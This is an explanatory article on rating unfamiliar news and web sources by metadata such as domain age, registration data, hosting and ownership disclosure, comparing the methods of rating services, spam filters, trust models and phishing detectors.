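# Judging unknown sources by their metadata: domain age, language, ownership and hosting

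## What it means to judge a source by its metadata

The operators of search engines, news aggregators and spam filters constantly encounter websites they know nothing about. Many judge these sites by their metadata, meaning observable facts about a source other than the content it publishes, such as its domain registration date, hosting company, language and owner. Security researchers have long used metadata to catch phishing and scam sites early, and others have since applied the method to news. It is fast, takes little effort and works before anyone has checked a story. But it can also penalise honest sites for being new, poorly funded or foreign, so people disagree about whether to use it.

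Suppose a website that appears to be a small town's local paper reported this morning that the town's water company had concealed failed safety tests. No other outlet has the story. The owner registered the domain three weeks ago and rents space from a cheap mass-market host, and the articles are in a language that the rating system has rarely processed. The site could belong to two laid-off reporters with a real scoop or to someone who invents local papers for the advertising money.

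### The missing track record

The obvious way to judge a source is by its track record, meaning how many of its past claims were right or wrong when checked. *Knowledge-Based Trust*, a 2015 paper by Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, makes this idea precise by defining a source's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct. To estimate that probability, the team extracted 2.8 billion simple statements from the web, each a triple such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA), and compared what different pages gave for the same item. The reasoning is circular, since a source counts as accurate if its facts are correct and a fact counts as correct if accurate sources give it. So the program starts with a guess about every source's accuracy, works out which facts are probably true, rescores the sources and repeats until the scores stabilize.

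An unknown source has no track record, or one too short to judge it by. Most individual web pages fit this description. In the Google data, 74% of addresses yielded fewer than five triples. Dong and colleagues partly solved this by pooling such pages with others from the same site, but a three-week-old site has few pages to pool. Their method also needs several sources that state a value for the same item, and a scoop has only one.

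A short record can mislead as badly as a missing one. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, rated 300 domains from their articles alone. In the test they checked for errors, every misclassified domain had fewer than eight articles. Their classifier rated Fox News highly credible from one neutral, accurate article, while Media Bias/Fact Check, the rating site that supplied their labels, rates its credibility low. They also tested Llama 3.3, a language model, on an unfamiliar site, gooddaytemple.com. The model rated it low, and the main reason in its output was that it could find no track record. The rating happened to match the label, but the same reason would give a town paper with no track record a low rating even if its story were true.

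Waiting for a source to build up a record can also take too long. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (Nakov, Sencar and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that for some very viral claims, more than half of the sharing happens within ten minutes of the first post. The survey proposes profiling outlets in advance, on the premise that those which have published false content are more likely to do so again. For outlets with no record, it points to technical facts about the site, which an observer can collect even when there is little content and no established audience.

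### Where the metadata comes from

The domain's age comes from its registration record. A buyer orders a domain name from a registrar, a retailer such as Namecheap, which passes the order to the registry, the organisation that runs the ending (.com, .news, .fr). Registry and registrar usually both publish an entry for the name. For decades people read these entries through WHOIS, a protocol that returns plain text in whatever layout the operator chose. A newer protocol, RDAP, returns structured data. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the domain name system, made RDAP the definitive source for generic endings such as .com from 28 January 2025 (*Launching RDAP; Sunsetting WHOIS*, 2025). *WHOIS Right?* (Fernandez, Hureau and colleagues, 2024) describes how a program fetches a central list to find the registry's server, queries that server about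 the domain, and follows a referral to the registrar for the fuller entry.

For generic endings such as .com, ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026) requires registries and registrars to publish the domain's creation date and the registrar's name, and requires the registrar to publish the owner's country. Registries and registrars must redact the owner's name, street and telephone number where privacy law requires it, and may do so in other cases for commercial or technical reasons. An organisation's name appears if the owner agrees. If the owner registered through an accredited or affiliated privacy service, the entry shows that service's details instead, so the country listed may be the service's. The policy does not bind the registries of national endings. Fernandez and colleagues found that only 9% of those offered RDAP, so a newspaper under a small country's ending may be harder to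 look up than one under .com.

Under the policy, the creation date is when the registry's database created the entry, not when the publisher was founded. A newspaper founded in 1920 that moved to a new domain last month has a creation date of last month. The dates are mostly sound. Across 55 million domains, Fernandez and colleagues found conflicting creation dates for 5.7%, and 84% of those conflicts were under two days, which leaves less than 1% of domains with a larger gap. But larger gaps matter most for young sites such as the town paper, which is less than a month old. At one registrar, FastDomain, many records ran a month ahead of the registry's, probably because the firm lets customers cancel within 30 days and completes the registration afterwards.

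Hosting data starts from the site's IP address, the number to which its domain name points. Routing tables exchanged by network operators show which autonomous system the address belongs to. An autonomous system is a network run by one organisation, so knowing it is usually enough to identify the hosting company. Geolocation databases match the address to a country. In *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020) looked up the autonomous system and country for about 1,650 sites. The country was that of the server rather than the newsroom, and it was of little use because most of the sites in every group they studied were on American servers.

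A security certificate is a signed file that a server presents when a browser opens an encrypted connection. Anyone can read who issued it, how long it is valid and which other domains it covers. Some issuers check only that the applicant controls the domain, while others also verify the organisation behind it. These details can be hard to interpret. Hounsel and colleagues found that news groups often put many titles on one certificate, but cheap hosts do the same for unrelated customers, so a long list of domains is not a reliable sign of a respectable source.

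The publisher supplies the remaining facts, which are the language of the site, the owner named on the "about" page and the postal address. No one else confirms the name or the address. Software that cannot find such statements may guess instead. Eldifrawi and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 treated migrationcenter.co.uk as a visa service based on its name and gave it a medium rating, although the site carries a low one.

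### From a feature to a probability

A metadata prior is an estimate of a source's reliability made from its metadata before anyone has checked its claims. Two quantities go into it. The base rate is the share of unreliable sources among all the sources under judgment (which sources belong in that group is a hard problem of its own). The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a feature is among unreliable sources than among reliable ones. Bayes' rule combines them, and it is simplest in odds:

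odds of being unreliable, given the feature = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 10% of unknown sites are unreliable, and that 60% of the unreliable ones have a new domain against 20% of the reliable ones. The odds before are 1:9 and the likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3. The odds after are 3:9, a probability of 3/12, or 25%. The same sum in whole sites, for a thousand of them:

| | New domain | Older domain | Total |
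|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Reliable | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The new domain raises the chance that the town paper is unreliable from 10% to 25%, but three in four sites like it are still reliable. An older domain would have lowered the chance to about 5% (40 out of 760).

Many features that look suspicious have a likelihood ratio near 1, so they are almost useless as evidence. Hidden ownership may be one of them. DNSRF's *Privacy/Proxy Services* found that the registrant's data was not directly available for 88% of the abusive domains it analyzed, but owners of generic domains in general hide their details about as often.

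An analyst also can't simply multiply the ratios of several features together. If cheap hosting also had a ratio of 3 and were independent of domain age within each group, the odds for the town paper would rise to 9:9, an even chance. But new sites tend to start on cheap hosting. If every new site did, the hosting would add no information about a new site, so the figure would stay at 25%, and multiplying the ratios would count the same fact twice.

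Three measures describe how well a rule based on such features performs. Suppose a filter flags every new domain in the table. Its precision, the share of flagged sources that are unreliable, is 60 out of 240, or 25%. Its false positive rate, the share of reliable sources it flags, is 180 out of 900, or 20%. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random unreliable source as more suspect than a random reliable one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Domain age alone has an AUC of 0.70 here, with ties counted as half.

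Of these, only precision depends on the base rate, so it can fall sharply while the other two stay the same. With the same feature and a base rate of 50%, three quarters of flagged sites would be unreliable. At a base rate of 1%, only about 3% would be. This matters because researchers often train and test on balanced collections. Hounsel and colleagues built theirs from roughly equal numbers of disinformation, news and other sites, and their classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 for disinformation. When they ran it on live traffic and checked a sample by hand, precision on the sites it labelled disinformation was 0.05. They attributed part of the drop to how rare such sites are in practice.

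### What the estimate is for

Whether the 25% figure is useful depends on what someone does with it. An operator who blocks every new domain in the table removes 60 unreliable sites and 180 reliable ones. Ranking those domains lower misjudges the same sites but does less harm, because a determined reader can still find the town paper, though fewer readers will. The estimate is more useful to an editor with limited time who is choosing what to check first. One in four new domains is unreliable, compared with one in ten sites overall, and checking a site that turns out to be reliable wastes only a few minutes.

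Hounsel and colleagues called a precision of 0.05 "sufficient for plausible deployment" because people would review the flagged sites and discard the false alarms. Their trial found two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported. In their example, software flags a new domain that has a local newspaper's name but is hosted overseas, and a human moderator then checks whether the newspaper exists. If the classifier blocked sites automatically, 19 of every 20 sites it blocked would be false alarms.

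The reliability of a source is also different from the truth of one claim. Eldifrawi and colleagues give the example of an honest expert with a clouded memory, and a dishonest site can likewise copy the correct football scores. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that unreliable sites get 40% of their stories wrong and reliable ones 5%. Looking up the domain's age raises the probability that the site is unreliable from 10% to 25%, but it raises the probability that the water story is false only from 8.5% to about 14%. If a reporter rings the laboratory and finds the story false, that single check changes the estimate for the site far more, moving the odds that it is unreliable from 3:9 (25%) to 24:9 (73%).

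Nakov (2020), in *Can We Spot the "Fake News" Before It Was Even Written?*, describes how automatic fact-checking connects the two levels. An article's score is the sum of a score for its language and a score for its website. A claim's score is found by multiplying each article's reliability by its stance on the claim, from −1 for disagreement to 1 for agreement, and adding the results for all the articles that discuss it. Nakov calls these formulas oversimplifications, but they show why a scoop is hard to judge. When forty articles discuss a claim, a bad guess about one website has little effect on the claim's score. The water story has only one article, so whatever the system assumes about that website directly affects the score.

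There are four main views on what to assume about an unknown source. The first is to give it the initial trust that the record of similar sources suggests. The second is to make new sources wait or pay before they are trusted, because a fly-by-night operator would not spend the time or money. The third is to give credit to sources that disclose their owner and address. The fourth is to start all sources equal and ignore registration dates and hosting costs until somebody has checked what the source published.

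## Which features are used, and by whom

Most rating systems in use combine several of these views. A single score may be higher for an older domain, lower for a hidden owner, and the same for a source with no record as for one with a clean record. Some operators publish their formula, while others name the features but not the weights. Google holds a patent on methods it has never confirmed using.

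### Spotting junk sites by how they are built

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British non-profit founded in 2018, tried to rate news sites from their metadata. It wanted to cut off the advertising income of sites that deceive their readers, so it rated sites for "disinformation risk" and supplied the ratings to advertisers and the firms that place their adverts. EU DisinfoLab, a research group that hosted GDI's co-founder Clare Melford for a webinar, reported that GDI planned to rate domains as they appeared, based on how each site was created and structured rather than on its content.

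One of Melford's cases resembles the town paper. A Canadian journalist found that several sites posing as local Quebec papers belonged to one Ukrainian, who was earning about $1,300 a month from the adverts. The sites had similar structures and often reused the same articles. The owner also sold advertising on all of them through one Google account, which revealed the connection.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) built its first prototype in 2018. According to GDI (2019), it was a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, and used more than twenty technical metadata signals and over 300 known junk domains. *Designing the Index* (Mousavizadeh and Srinivasan, 2019) reviewed other projects against disinformation and found none that assessed the metadata of news domains. *Rating the disinformation risks of news domains* (Srinivasan and Fagan, 2019) then described a larger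 classifier based on 20,000 known disinformation domains, although GDI was still deciding which metadata flags to include.

*Rating Disinformation Risk* (Srinivasan, December 2019) set out the full method. A site's overall score was the plain average of four "pillars", each scored from 0 (maximum risk) to 100. Analysts scored Content from ten anonymised articles and Operations from the site's published policies and its disclosures about owners and funding. Context, roughly the site's reputation, came from a survey of media experts. The classifier scored Structure from 23 metadata signals and could give only 0 or 100, so its result changed the overall score by 25 points. A site with 70 on each of the other pillars would score 77.5 if the classifier passed it and 52.5 if it did not.

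GDI piloted the method on 31 news sites in Britain and 31 in South Africa. Every site scored 100 on the Structure pillar, so GDI left it out and averaged the other three. Most of these sites had large audiences, and GDI had designed the classifier for the "long tail" of obscure ones. But the pilot also included a few sites flagged for low-quality, untrusted news, and those scored 100 too.

Outsiders cannot tell which features the classifier relied on, because Srinivasan lists the indicators for the other three pillars but not the 23 signals. Srinivasan also gives no error rate. The examples in the text are a site's advertisements, format, content, language, topics and hostility towards particular groups. Several of these depend on what the site publishes, so the pillar was broader than the approach Melford had described. "Language" is ambiguous, since it could refer to the language a site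 is written in, such as Polish, or to abusive wording.

In GDI's description of its scale, Srinivasan and Fagan associated high risk with junk sites that are "hastily assembled" and low risk with sites that are "more established, trusted and credible". If GDI chose its training examples along those lines, domain age would predict the rating partly by definition.

GDI later dropped the Structure pillar from its published country ratings. The Global Disinformation Index's *Disinformation Risk Assessment* (2022) scored 69 American news sites on Content and Operations only. GDI drew them from the 120 news sites with the most traffic, which excluded obscure newcomers. Ownership was now one of six equally weighted Operations indicators. The first part of the indicator measured how openly the site explained its ownership structure, and the second measured how many separate executives or board-level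 decision-makers it listed. Two reporters running their own paper would struggle with the second part. Each part was worth about four points in 100 (half of a sixth of a half).

In an October presentation, the Global Disinformation Index (2022) still described automated classifiers that searched for the long tail of junk sites, but it is unclear whether the classifiers used registration or hosting data.

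In May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded GDI's internal records in an investigation of alleged advertising boycotts. GDI's staff fell from 22 to four and it stopped publishing its list of high-risk sites for advertisers, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, which cites GDI's lawsuit against the commission. The commission withdrew the demand in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026).

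The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) still presented itself as a provider of risk ratings for news sites in its *Report September 2025* (2025). The summary in its *Report March 2026* (2026) covers research on Germany and Canada and mentions no ratings. Its *About Us* page now describes its work as mapping the revenue from harmful content. Nothing in these documents suggests that the Structure classifier is still used to rate sites.

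### Points for audience, age and country

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) relies on human reviewers, who read at least ten headlines and five full stories from each outlet. It then adds facts about the outlet that have nothing to do with those stories. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, last updated in August 2026, gives the whole formula for its credibility level:

| Component | Points |
|---|---|
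| Factual reporting | 0 (low) to 4 (very high) |
| Political bias | 0 (questionable, conspiracy or pseudoscience) to 3 (least biased) |
| Monthly page views | 0 below 250,000; 1 up to 3 million; 2 above that |
| Ten years or more in existence | 1 |
| Press freedom in the outlet's country | −1 for "limited freedom"; −2 for "total oppression" |

MBFC rates an outlet "high credibility" for six points or more, "medium" for three to five and "low" for two or fewer. For the last row, it averages the scores of the outlet's country on two 0-to-100 indexes, one from Reporters Without Borders and one from Freedom House. The outlet loses one point if that average is below 50, and two if it is below 25.

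Audience and age can therefore add three points out of ten. In MBFC's own worked example, the Bangkok Post gets only one point for factual reporting, which MBFC rates "mixed", and two for bias. High traffic and a long history add three, and MBFC subtracts one for Thailand's press freedom, so the total is five, or medium. A small new outlet in the same country with the same marks for facts and bias would get two points and a low rating. In a freer country, the Bangkok Post would get six and count as highly credible despite its mixed factual record.

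A new outlet with top marks for facts and bias scores seven, which is enough for a high rating without the extra points for readership or age. In a country in the "total oppression" band, the same outlet scores five and can't earn a high rating until it gains readers or has been running for ten years, whatever it publishes. There is reason to be wary of news from a heavily censored country, but the published rule deducts as many points from an independent outlet there as from a state mouthpiece.

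Disclosure affects MBFC's credibility score through the factual rating, a quarter of which depends on whether the outlet has an "about" page and identifies its owner, funding, authors and location. An outlet that discloses none of these but is otherwise perfect drops from "very high" to "mostly factual" and loses two credibility points. In severe cases, MBFC may class an outlet as "questionable" because nobody can establish who owns or is responsible for it, which automatically makes it low credibility. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, also has a criterion for ownership disclosure.

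MBFC scores the track records of new outlets leniently. Failed fact checks make up 40% of the factual rating, and an outlet with none gets the best possible mark on that part, even if fact-checkers have never examined it. MBFC's reviewers can add misinformation they find themselves, but they have few chances to find any on a site with only a handful of articles.

These choices affect more than MBFC's readers. MBFC cites a study that found it mentioned in 372 scholarly papers. Its credibility levels already factor in a site's age and traffic, so using them to test whether older or more popular sites are more reliable is partly circular. MBFC's separate factual rating avoids this problem for age and traffic, but not for disclosure.

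### Penalties for new domains

Scam checkers rely more on metadata, because a fraudulent shop may publish nothing that a fact-checker could verify. ScamAdviser, a consumer service, gives any web address a trust score out of 100. It says the factors include the domain's age, the server's location, the other sites on that server and whether the registration record hides the owner. A recent registration lowers the score, as does a registrar or server that many scammers use.

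ScamAdviser does not publish how it weights each feature, but it tells users that a hidden owner lowers a site's score only slightly. DNSRF's figures on hidden ownership suggest that even a small deduction is hard to justify.

Security firms can be much stricter about age. Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls, puts domains in a "newly registered" category for 32 days after registration or a change of owner. In 2019 its researchers advised customers to block the whole category, accepting that this would block some harmless sites. Their main evidence was that more than 70% of new domains were malicious, suspicious or unsuitable for work. But "suspicious" included parked domains and pages with too little content to classify, so the share known to do harm was far smaller.

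Spamhaus, which supplies blocklists to mail operators, has a narrower list of new domains and old ones that have suddenly become active. Each domain stays on the list for only 24 hours.

SpamAssassin, a free mail filter, adds up points for suspicious features and by default marks a message as spam when the total reaches five. Its rules have added 1.5 points if the sender's domain is less than a week old, 1 point in the second week and 0.8 from then until day 28. Another rule adds about half a point for certain newer domain endings that spammers often use.

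Spamhaus would have dropped the three-week-old town paper from the list long ago. SpamAssassin would add 0.8 points to the paper's newsletter, which would rarely be enough on its own to mark it as spam. A company that followed Palo Alto's advice would block its staff from the site for another week and a half. None of these systems judges whether the water story is true. They are built to detect phishing, malware and spam, and a rule that works for those may not work for journalism.

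### What is known about Google

Search marketers have argued for two decades about whether Google prefers old domains. Much of the belief that it does goes back to a patent, *Information Retrieval Based on Historical Data*, which Google's engineers filed in 2003 and received in 2008. They reasoned that legitimate owners often pay for a domain several years ahead, while spammers rarely use one for more than a year, so a distant expiry date could count in a site's favour. They also proposed looking for contact details that change often, frequent moves between hosting companies, and name servers (the machines that direct visitors to a domain's address) that mainly serve bulk registrations.

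In one of the patent's examples, a page that appeared yesterday and already has ten links may outrank a ten-year-old page with a hundred, because it is gaining links faster. A patent is evidence that a company thought a method worth protecting, but it does not establish that the company used it.

Better evidence came in 2024, when Google accidentally exposed internal documentation for one of its programming interfaces. Rand Fishkin and Mike King, two search marketing specialists, published analyses of it that May. The documentation describes a field called hostAge, which holds the earliest date Google saw any page on a host. According to its note, Google uses the field to "sandbox fresh spam", or hold it back, when serving results. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from outdated or incomplete information. The documents don't show how much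 weight Google gives each field, and a field can remain in documentation after engineers stop using it.

The date in hostAge also differs from the registration date, so a domain that someone bought in 2010 and left empty until last month could count as new.

Google's staff have consistently played down domain age. Matt Cutts, one of the patent's inventors and then head of Google's web spam team, said in a 2010 video that a six-month-old domain differed little from a year-old one, and that a site should be able to appear in results after a couple of months. John Mueller, who answers site owners' questions for Google, wrote in 2019 that domain age "helps nothing". Mueller had also pointed out in 2009 that many domain endings publish no expiry dates, which would make it difficult to compare registration lengths.

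These statements fit the leaked note if Google gives old domains no bonus but has used a site's newness against suspected spam. Mueller's separate denial that any "sandbox" exists is harder to reconcile with the note, unless he meant a sandbox that holds back all new sites. There is reasonable evidence that Google has recorded when it first saw a site and used that date against spam, but no good evidence that it rewards old registrations. Companies that sell aged domains often claim that Google rewards them, but these companies profit from the belief and have no access to the ranking system.

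### The features compared

The table separates features that operators openly say they use from those that appear only in a patent, a leak or an ambiguous description. GDI's 23 unpublished signals could have included any of the first six features.

| Feature | Openly used | Use not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Age | MBFC (+1 at ten years); ScamAdviser, Palo Alto Networks, Spamhaus and SpamAssassin (new domains count against a site) | Google (patent and leak; staff deny that age helps) |
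| Registration length | None of these systems | Google (patent; longer counts in favour) |
| Domain ending | SpamAssassin (about half a point against some endings) | None known |
| Registrar | ScamAdviser (against, if scammers favour it) | Google (patent; bulk registrations count against) |
| Hosting company | ScamAdviser (against, if the server hosts suspect sites) | Google (patent; frequent moves count against) |
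| Country | MBFC (−1 or −2 for low press freedom); ScamAdviser (server location, weight unpublished) | None known |
| Language | None of these systems | GDI in 2019 (may mean wording) |
| Declared owner | MBFC (part of the 25% for disclosure); GDI in 2022 (about 4 points in 100 for openness); ScamAdviser (slight deduction if hidden); NewsGuard | Google (patent; unstable contact details count against) |

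Age is the most widely used feature, but the systems measure it from different starting points. MBFC counts from the founding of the outlet, the security firms mostly from the registration of the domain, and Google's leaked field from when Google first found a page on the site. A long-established newspaper that moved to a newly registered domain last month would therefore get MBFC's age bonus but also appear on Palo Alto's list of new domains.

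## The case for judging newcomers by the record of similar sources

When SpamAssassin adds spam points for a week-old domain, or MBFC adds a credibility point for ten years in existence, the operator is judging a source by how similar sources have behaved. Defenders see this as ordinary inference. An insurer prices a new driver's policy from the accident rates of other drivers of the same age, and few people would expect it to ignore those rates until the driver has a record.

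Supporters mainly argue that ignoring the record of similar sources wastes information. In the example of a thousand unknown sites, an editor who checked the 240 new domains would find 60 unreliable ones, compared with about 24 if the editor checked 240 sites at random.

They also argue that a newcomer gets some starting value anyway. A search engine has to rank the town paper's water story this morning. MBFC's best mark for an outlet with no failed fact checks is a generous starting value, and Palo Alto's advice to block every new domain is a harsh one. A value taken from the record of similar sources is at least based on some evidence. But this argument proves less than the first, because a system could give every newcomer the same starting value. The case for using different values depends on whether the groups actually differ.

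### How software learns a stereotype

Researchers have turned this view into working models for multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs, called agents, deal with one another. An agent must decide whether to rely on a stranger with which it has no history. In *Trust beyond reputation*, Liu, Datta and Rzadca (2011) proposed StereoTrust, a model in which an agent bases its first guess about a stranger on its own dealings with similar agents. A news aggregator could use StereoTrust on the town paper by counting each story it had checked as a dealing that succeeded or failed.

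The aggregator first needs features that separate honest sources from dishonest ones. StereoTrust ranks features by information gain, which is the amount by which knowing a feature reduces uncertainty. It measures uncertainty as entropy, where p is the share of honest sources:

entropy = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

With ten honest and ten dishonest sources, the entropy is 1, its maximum. If a feature splits them into one set of eight honest and two dishonest sources and another of two honest and eight dishonest, the entropy within each set is 0.72, so the gain is 0.28. A feature that leaves both sets evenly mixed has a gain of zero, and the aggregator can drop it.

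Each value of a chosen feature then defines a group, and a source can belong to several. The aggregator adds up its successes and failures with all the members of a group and calculates its trust in that group:

trust in group = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

Adding 1 to the number of correct stories and 2 to the total keeps the estimate near 0.5 when there is little evidence. If the aggregator has checked 30 stories from local papers and found 27 correct, the estimate for that group is 28/32, or 0.875. If it has also checked ten stories from sites on cheap hosts and found four correct, the estimate for that group is 5/12, or 0.42. The town paper belongs to both groups. StereoTrust weights each group by its share of the checked stories, here three quarters and one quarter, so the paper starts at about 0.76.

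Those weights are a weak point because they reflect how often the aggregator has dealt with a group, not how useful the group is for judging its members. If the aggregator had checked 300 stories from cheap hosts instead of ten, with the same share correct, cheap hosting would dominate the estimate and the paper would start at about 0.44. Selecting features by information gain helps, but it doesn't change the weights of the groups that remain.

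An agent with little experience can borrow stereotypes from other agents. It scores each provider by how often that provider's stereotypes have predicted the outcome correctly, and gives more weight to those with higher scores. Agents are supposed to share a stereotype only after they have dealt with the group enough to be statistically confident in it.

Liu and colleagues also built an enhanced version, d-StereoTrust, which divides each group into members that have mostly treated the agent well and those that have mostly treated it badly. The agent then asks other agents what share of their dealings with the stranger succeeded, and uses the answers to decide which subgroup the stranger resembles more. This offers no advantage for a source that is new to everyone, because d-StereoTrust then falls back on the basic model.

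### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on Epinions, a site where users reviewed products and rated each other's reviews. They collected about 5 million ratings of 224,500 reviews, then chose 20 users to act as judges and 150 reviewers as targets. The groups were product categories, so a judge might expect good jazz reviews from people who also reviewed hi-fi equipment. They measured the average gap between predicted trust and the reviewer's actual average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1.

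The basic model had an average error of 0.101 and the enhanced version 0.051, compared with 0.129 for averaging the opinions of trusted group members without stereotypes. But Liu and colleagues concede that the basic model fitted the data poorly. Over 91% of the ratings were "very helpful" or "most helpful", so the judges had met few bad reviewers and overestimated the ones they were shown.

They then simulated a more hostile community of 200 agents, 40% of them dishonest:

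| Method | Error on honest agents | Error on dishonest agents | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-StereoTrust | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| EigenTrust (trust passed along a network) | 0.149 | 0.100 | 0.126 |
| Averaged feedback from other agents | 0.145 | 0.164 | 0.154 |
| Basic StereoTrust | 0.131 | 0.259 | 0.179 |

Only the basic model, of the four, works for a complete newcomer. It made its largest errors on dishonest agents, which are the most important ones for a trust system to catch. This happened even though the simulation favoured stereotypes. Honest agents wrote 70% of their reviews in four of the twelve categories, and dishonest agents wrote 70% of theirs in a different four.

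Ten agents, each with fewer than five past dealings, had an average error of 0.124 when they borrowed stereotypes from providers with good scores. That was about 13% lower than when they asked providers at random, and also lower than the 0.179 of an experienced agent relying on its own stereotypes.

*Bootstrapping Trust Evaluations Through Stereotypes* (2010), by Christopher Burnett, Timothy Norman and Katia Sycara, uses a decision tree instead of groups. Agents build the tree with a learning method called M5. It is a sequence of questions about a stranger's profile that leads to a predicted chance of a good outcome. For example, the first question might be whether a domain is under a month old and, only if it is, the next might be whether the host is cheap, so cheap hosting can affect the prediction for new sites but not for old ones. Each stranger ends up on a single branch, which avoids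 StereoTrust's problem of how to weight overlapping groups. Liu and colleagues counter that explicit groups are easier for people to interpret, but they did not test the two models against each other.

Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013) reported in *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* that stereotypes improved confidence in trust estimates when agents had little direct experience or reputation to go on. They also used stereotypes to detect bias in the opinions agents received from others.

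A stereotype can also change the behaviour it is meant to predict. Şensoy (2014) modelled biased trust in a repeated prisoners' dilemma, a game in which two players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. One player's bias could give the other a reason to cheat, because cooperating no longer earned enough trust to be worthwhile. A publisher that expects a low rating whatever it prints has a similar reason to stop paying for fact-checking.

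### A starting value that fades

Defenders of group judgments reply that the group should matter only at the start. As checks on the source itself accumulate, its own record should take over. A simple formula does this:

estimate = (s·m + k) / (s + n)

Here m is the average accuracy of the group, n is the number of the source's claims that somebody has checked, and k is the number of those that were correct. The weight s sets how much the group counts, as if the source started with s checked claims, a share m of them correct. StereoTrust uses the same formula for trust in a group, with a neutral m of 0.5 and s = 2. Burnett and colleagues combine a stereotype with a stranger's own reputation through subjective logic, a way of calculating with uncertain opinions. Its standard form also amounts to this formula with s = 2.

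Take s = 4 and suppose that a system treats a source as trusted once its estimate reaches 0.9. A source from a group that averages 0.75 starts at 0.75. After six correct claims out of six, its estimate is (3 + 6)/(4 + 6), or exactly 0.9. A source with a neutral start of 0.5 needs 16 correct claims in a row, and one from a group averaging 0.25 needs 26. With a heavier weight on the group, the gap grows:

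| Group average | Correct claims needed, s = 4 | Correct claims needed, s = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 30 |
| 0.50 | 16 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 26 | 130 |

With s = 4, coming from a group whose average is 0.25 lower reduces a source's score as much as one wrong claim. Either one takes 1 off the top of the fraction, and the source needs ten more correct claims to make up for it. This seems a modest penalty for an outlet whose stories fact-checkers examine every day. But the town paper may get only one story checked in a year, so 26 claims could take decades.

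The value of s should be large when the members of a group are nearly all alike, because the group average is then a good guide to a new member, and small when they vary widely. Under the usual statistical model (a beta distribution), the variance of the members' accuracy is m(1 − m)/(s + 1). For a group with an average of m = 0.75, s = 4 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.19, and s = 20 to one of about 0.09. A designer who has checked enough sources in the group can therefore estimate s instead of guessing it.

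The formula also assumes that a source's group does not affect whether anyone checks it. If a low starting value keeps people from seeing the town paper, n may stay at zero and the group's average may keep its full weight. This is one reason critics object on behalf of honest members of badly rated groups.

### The evidence from security

The best evidence for group judgments comes from the detection of phishing, in which criminals set up fake pages to steal passwords and bank details. *Spotting the Hook*, by Hranický, Horák and colleagues, uses data on 500,925 domains, including 68,353 confirmed phishing domains. Its 143 features came from the spelling of the domain name, the registration record, the security certificate, the network settings and the location of the servers, not from the pages themselves.

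The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier on 70% of the domains and tested them on the rest. The best caught 97% of the phishing domains, with a precision of 0.983 and a false positive rate of 0.27%. Registration features had the most influence on average. The four most important features were domain age, the registrar, the abuse record of the domain's ending, and a network setting that lets a site change servers quickly.

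The test behind these figures was easier than real use in two ways. First, about 14% of the domains were phishing, far more than a typical network would see. If the share were 0.15%, with the same detection and false positive rates, only about 35% of the domains the classifier flagged would be phishing. Second, the harmless domains came from Cisco's list of the million most popular, which would be unlikely to include a three-week-old local paper. The classifier therefore learned to distinguish phishing domains from popular ones, and its false positive rate for obscure, honest newcomers is unknown. Hranický and colleagues say that practical use would require more short-lived harmless domains.

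Other researchers have tried to catch malicious domains even earlier, when they are registered and there is no site to inspect. *PREDATOR*, a system from 2016, looked for signs such as bursts of registrations and batches of similar names. On five months of .com and .net registrations, it detected 70% of malicious domains with a false positive rate of 0.35%.

The Dutch registry, SIDN, has used a similar system called RegCheck on real newcomers. APNIC's *Assessing the risk of new .nl registrations using RegCheck* (2023), written by SIDN's staff, gives the 0.15% figure used above, the share of new .nl domains reported for abuse within 30 days. RegCheck scores each registration on eleven risk factors, such as odd character combinations in the name and inconsistencies in the buyer's details. On past data, it caught 48% of the malicious registrations, and 22% of the registrations it flagged were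 malicious. In three weeks of live use, it flagged 181 of 43,000 new domains, and SIDN's analysts judged 38 of those 181 (21%) to be risky.

Raising the probability from 0.15% to 22% takes a likelihood ratio of nearly 190, compared with 3 for the new domain in the thousand-site example, so group evidence can be very strong when the features are well chosen. The weights matter too. When SIDN's experts set fixed rules by hand instead of learning the weights from data, the system caught 9% of malicious registrations, and 0.55% of the registrations it flagged were malicious.

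The Belgian registry uses RegCheck with a much looser threshold. In DNS Belgium's *Blocking suspicious domains before they go live* (2025), researcher Thomas Daniels estimates that holding back about 30% of registrations catches about 80% of the fraudulent ones. The likelihood ratio is under 3, so most of the buyers stopped are honest. DNS Belgium accepts this because a flagged buyer keeps the domain and only has to prove their identity before using it. Head of research Maarten Bosteels said in SIDN Labs' *DNS Belgium and SIDN collaborate on ML project* that 200 identity requests to prevent 20 malicious registrations would be "a good trade-off".

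Abuse cases at .be fell by 30% in the seven months after RegCheck's launch in March 2024, compared with the same months a year earlier. The drop is encouraging, but comparing two years cannot rule out other causes, such as criminals moving to cheaper domain endings.

### Why it works on phishing, and what escapes it

Metadata works well against phishing because phishers must keep buying new domains. Once a domain appears on a blocklist, mail and network operators stop traffic to it, and a registrar or registry may shut it down. *INFERMAL* (2025) describes the result as a constant need for single-use domains. The cheapest way to meet that need is to buy many at once, which leaves traces in the registration data. Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues, researchers at ICANN, found that batch registrations were common and significantly predicted abuse rates.

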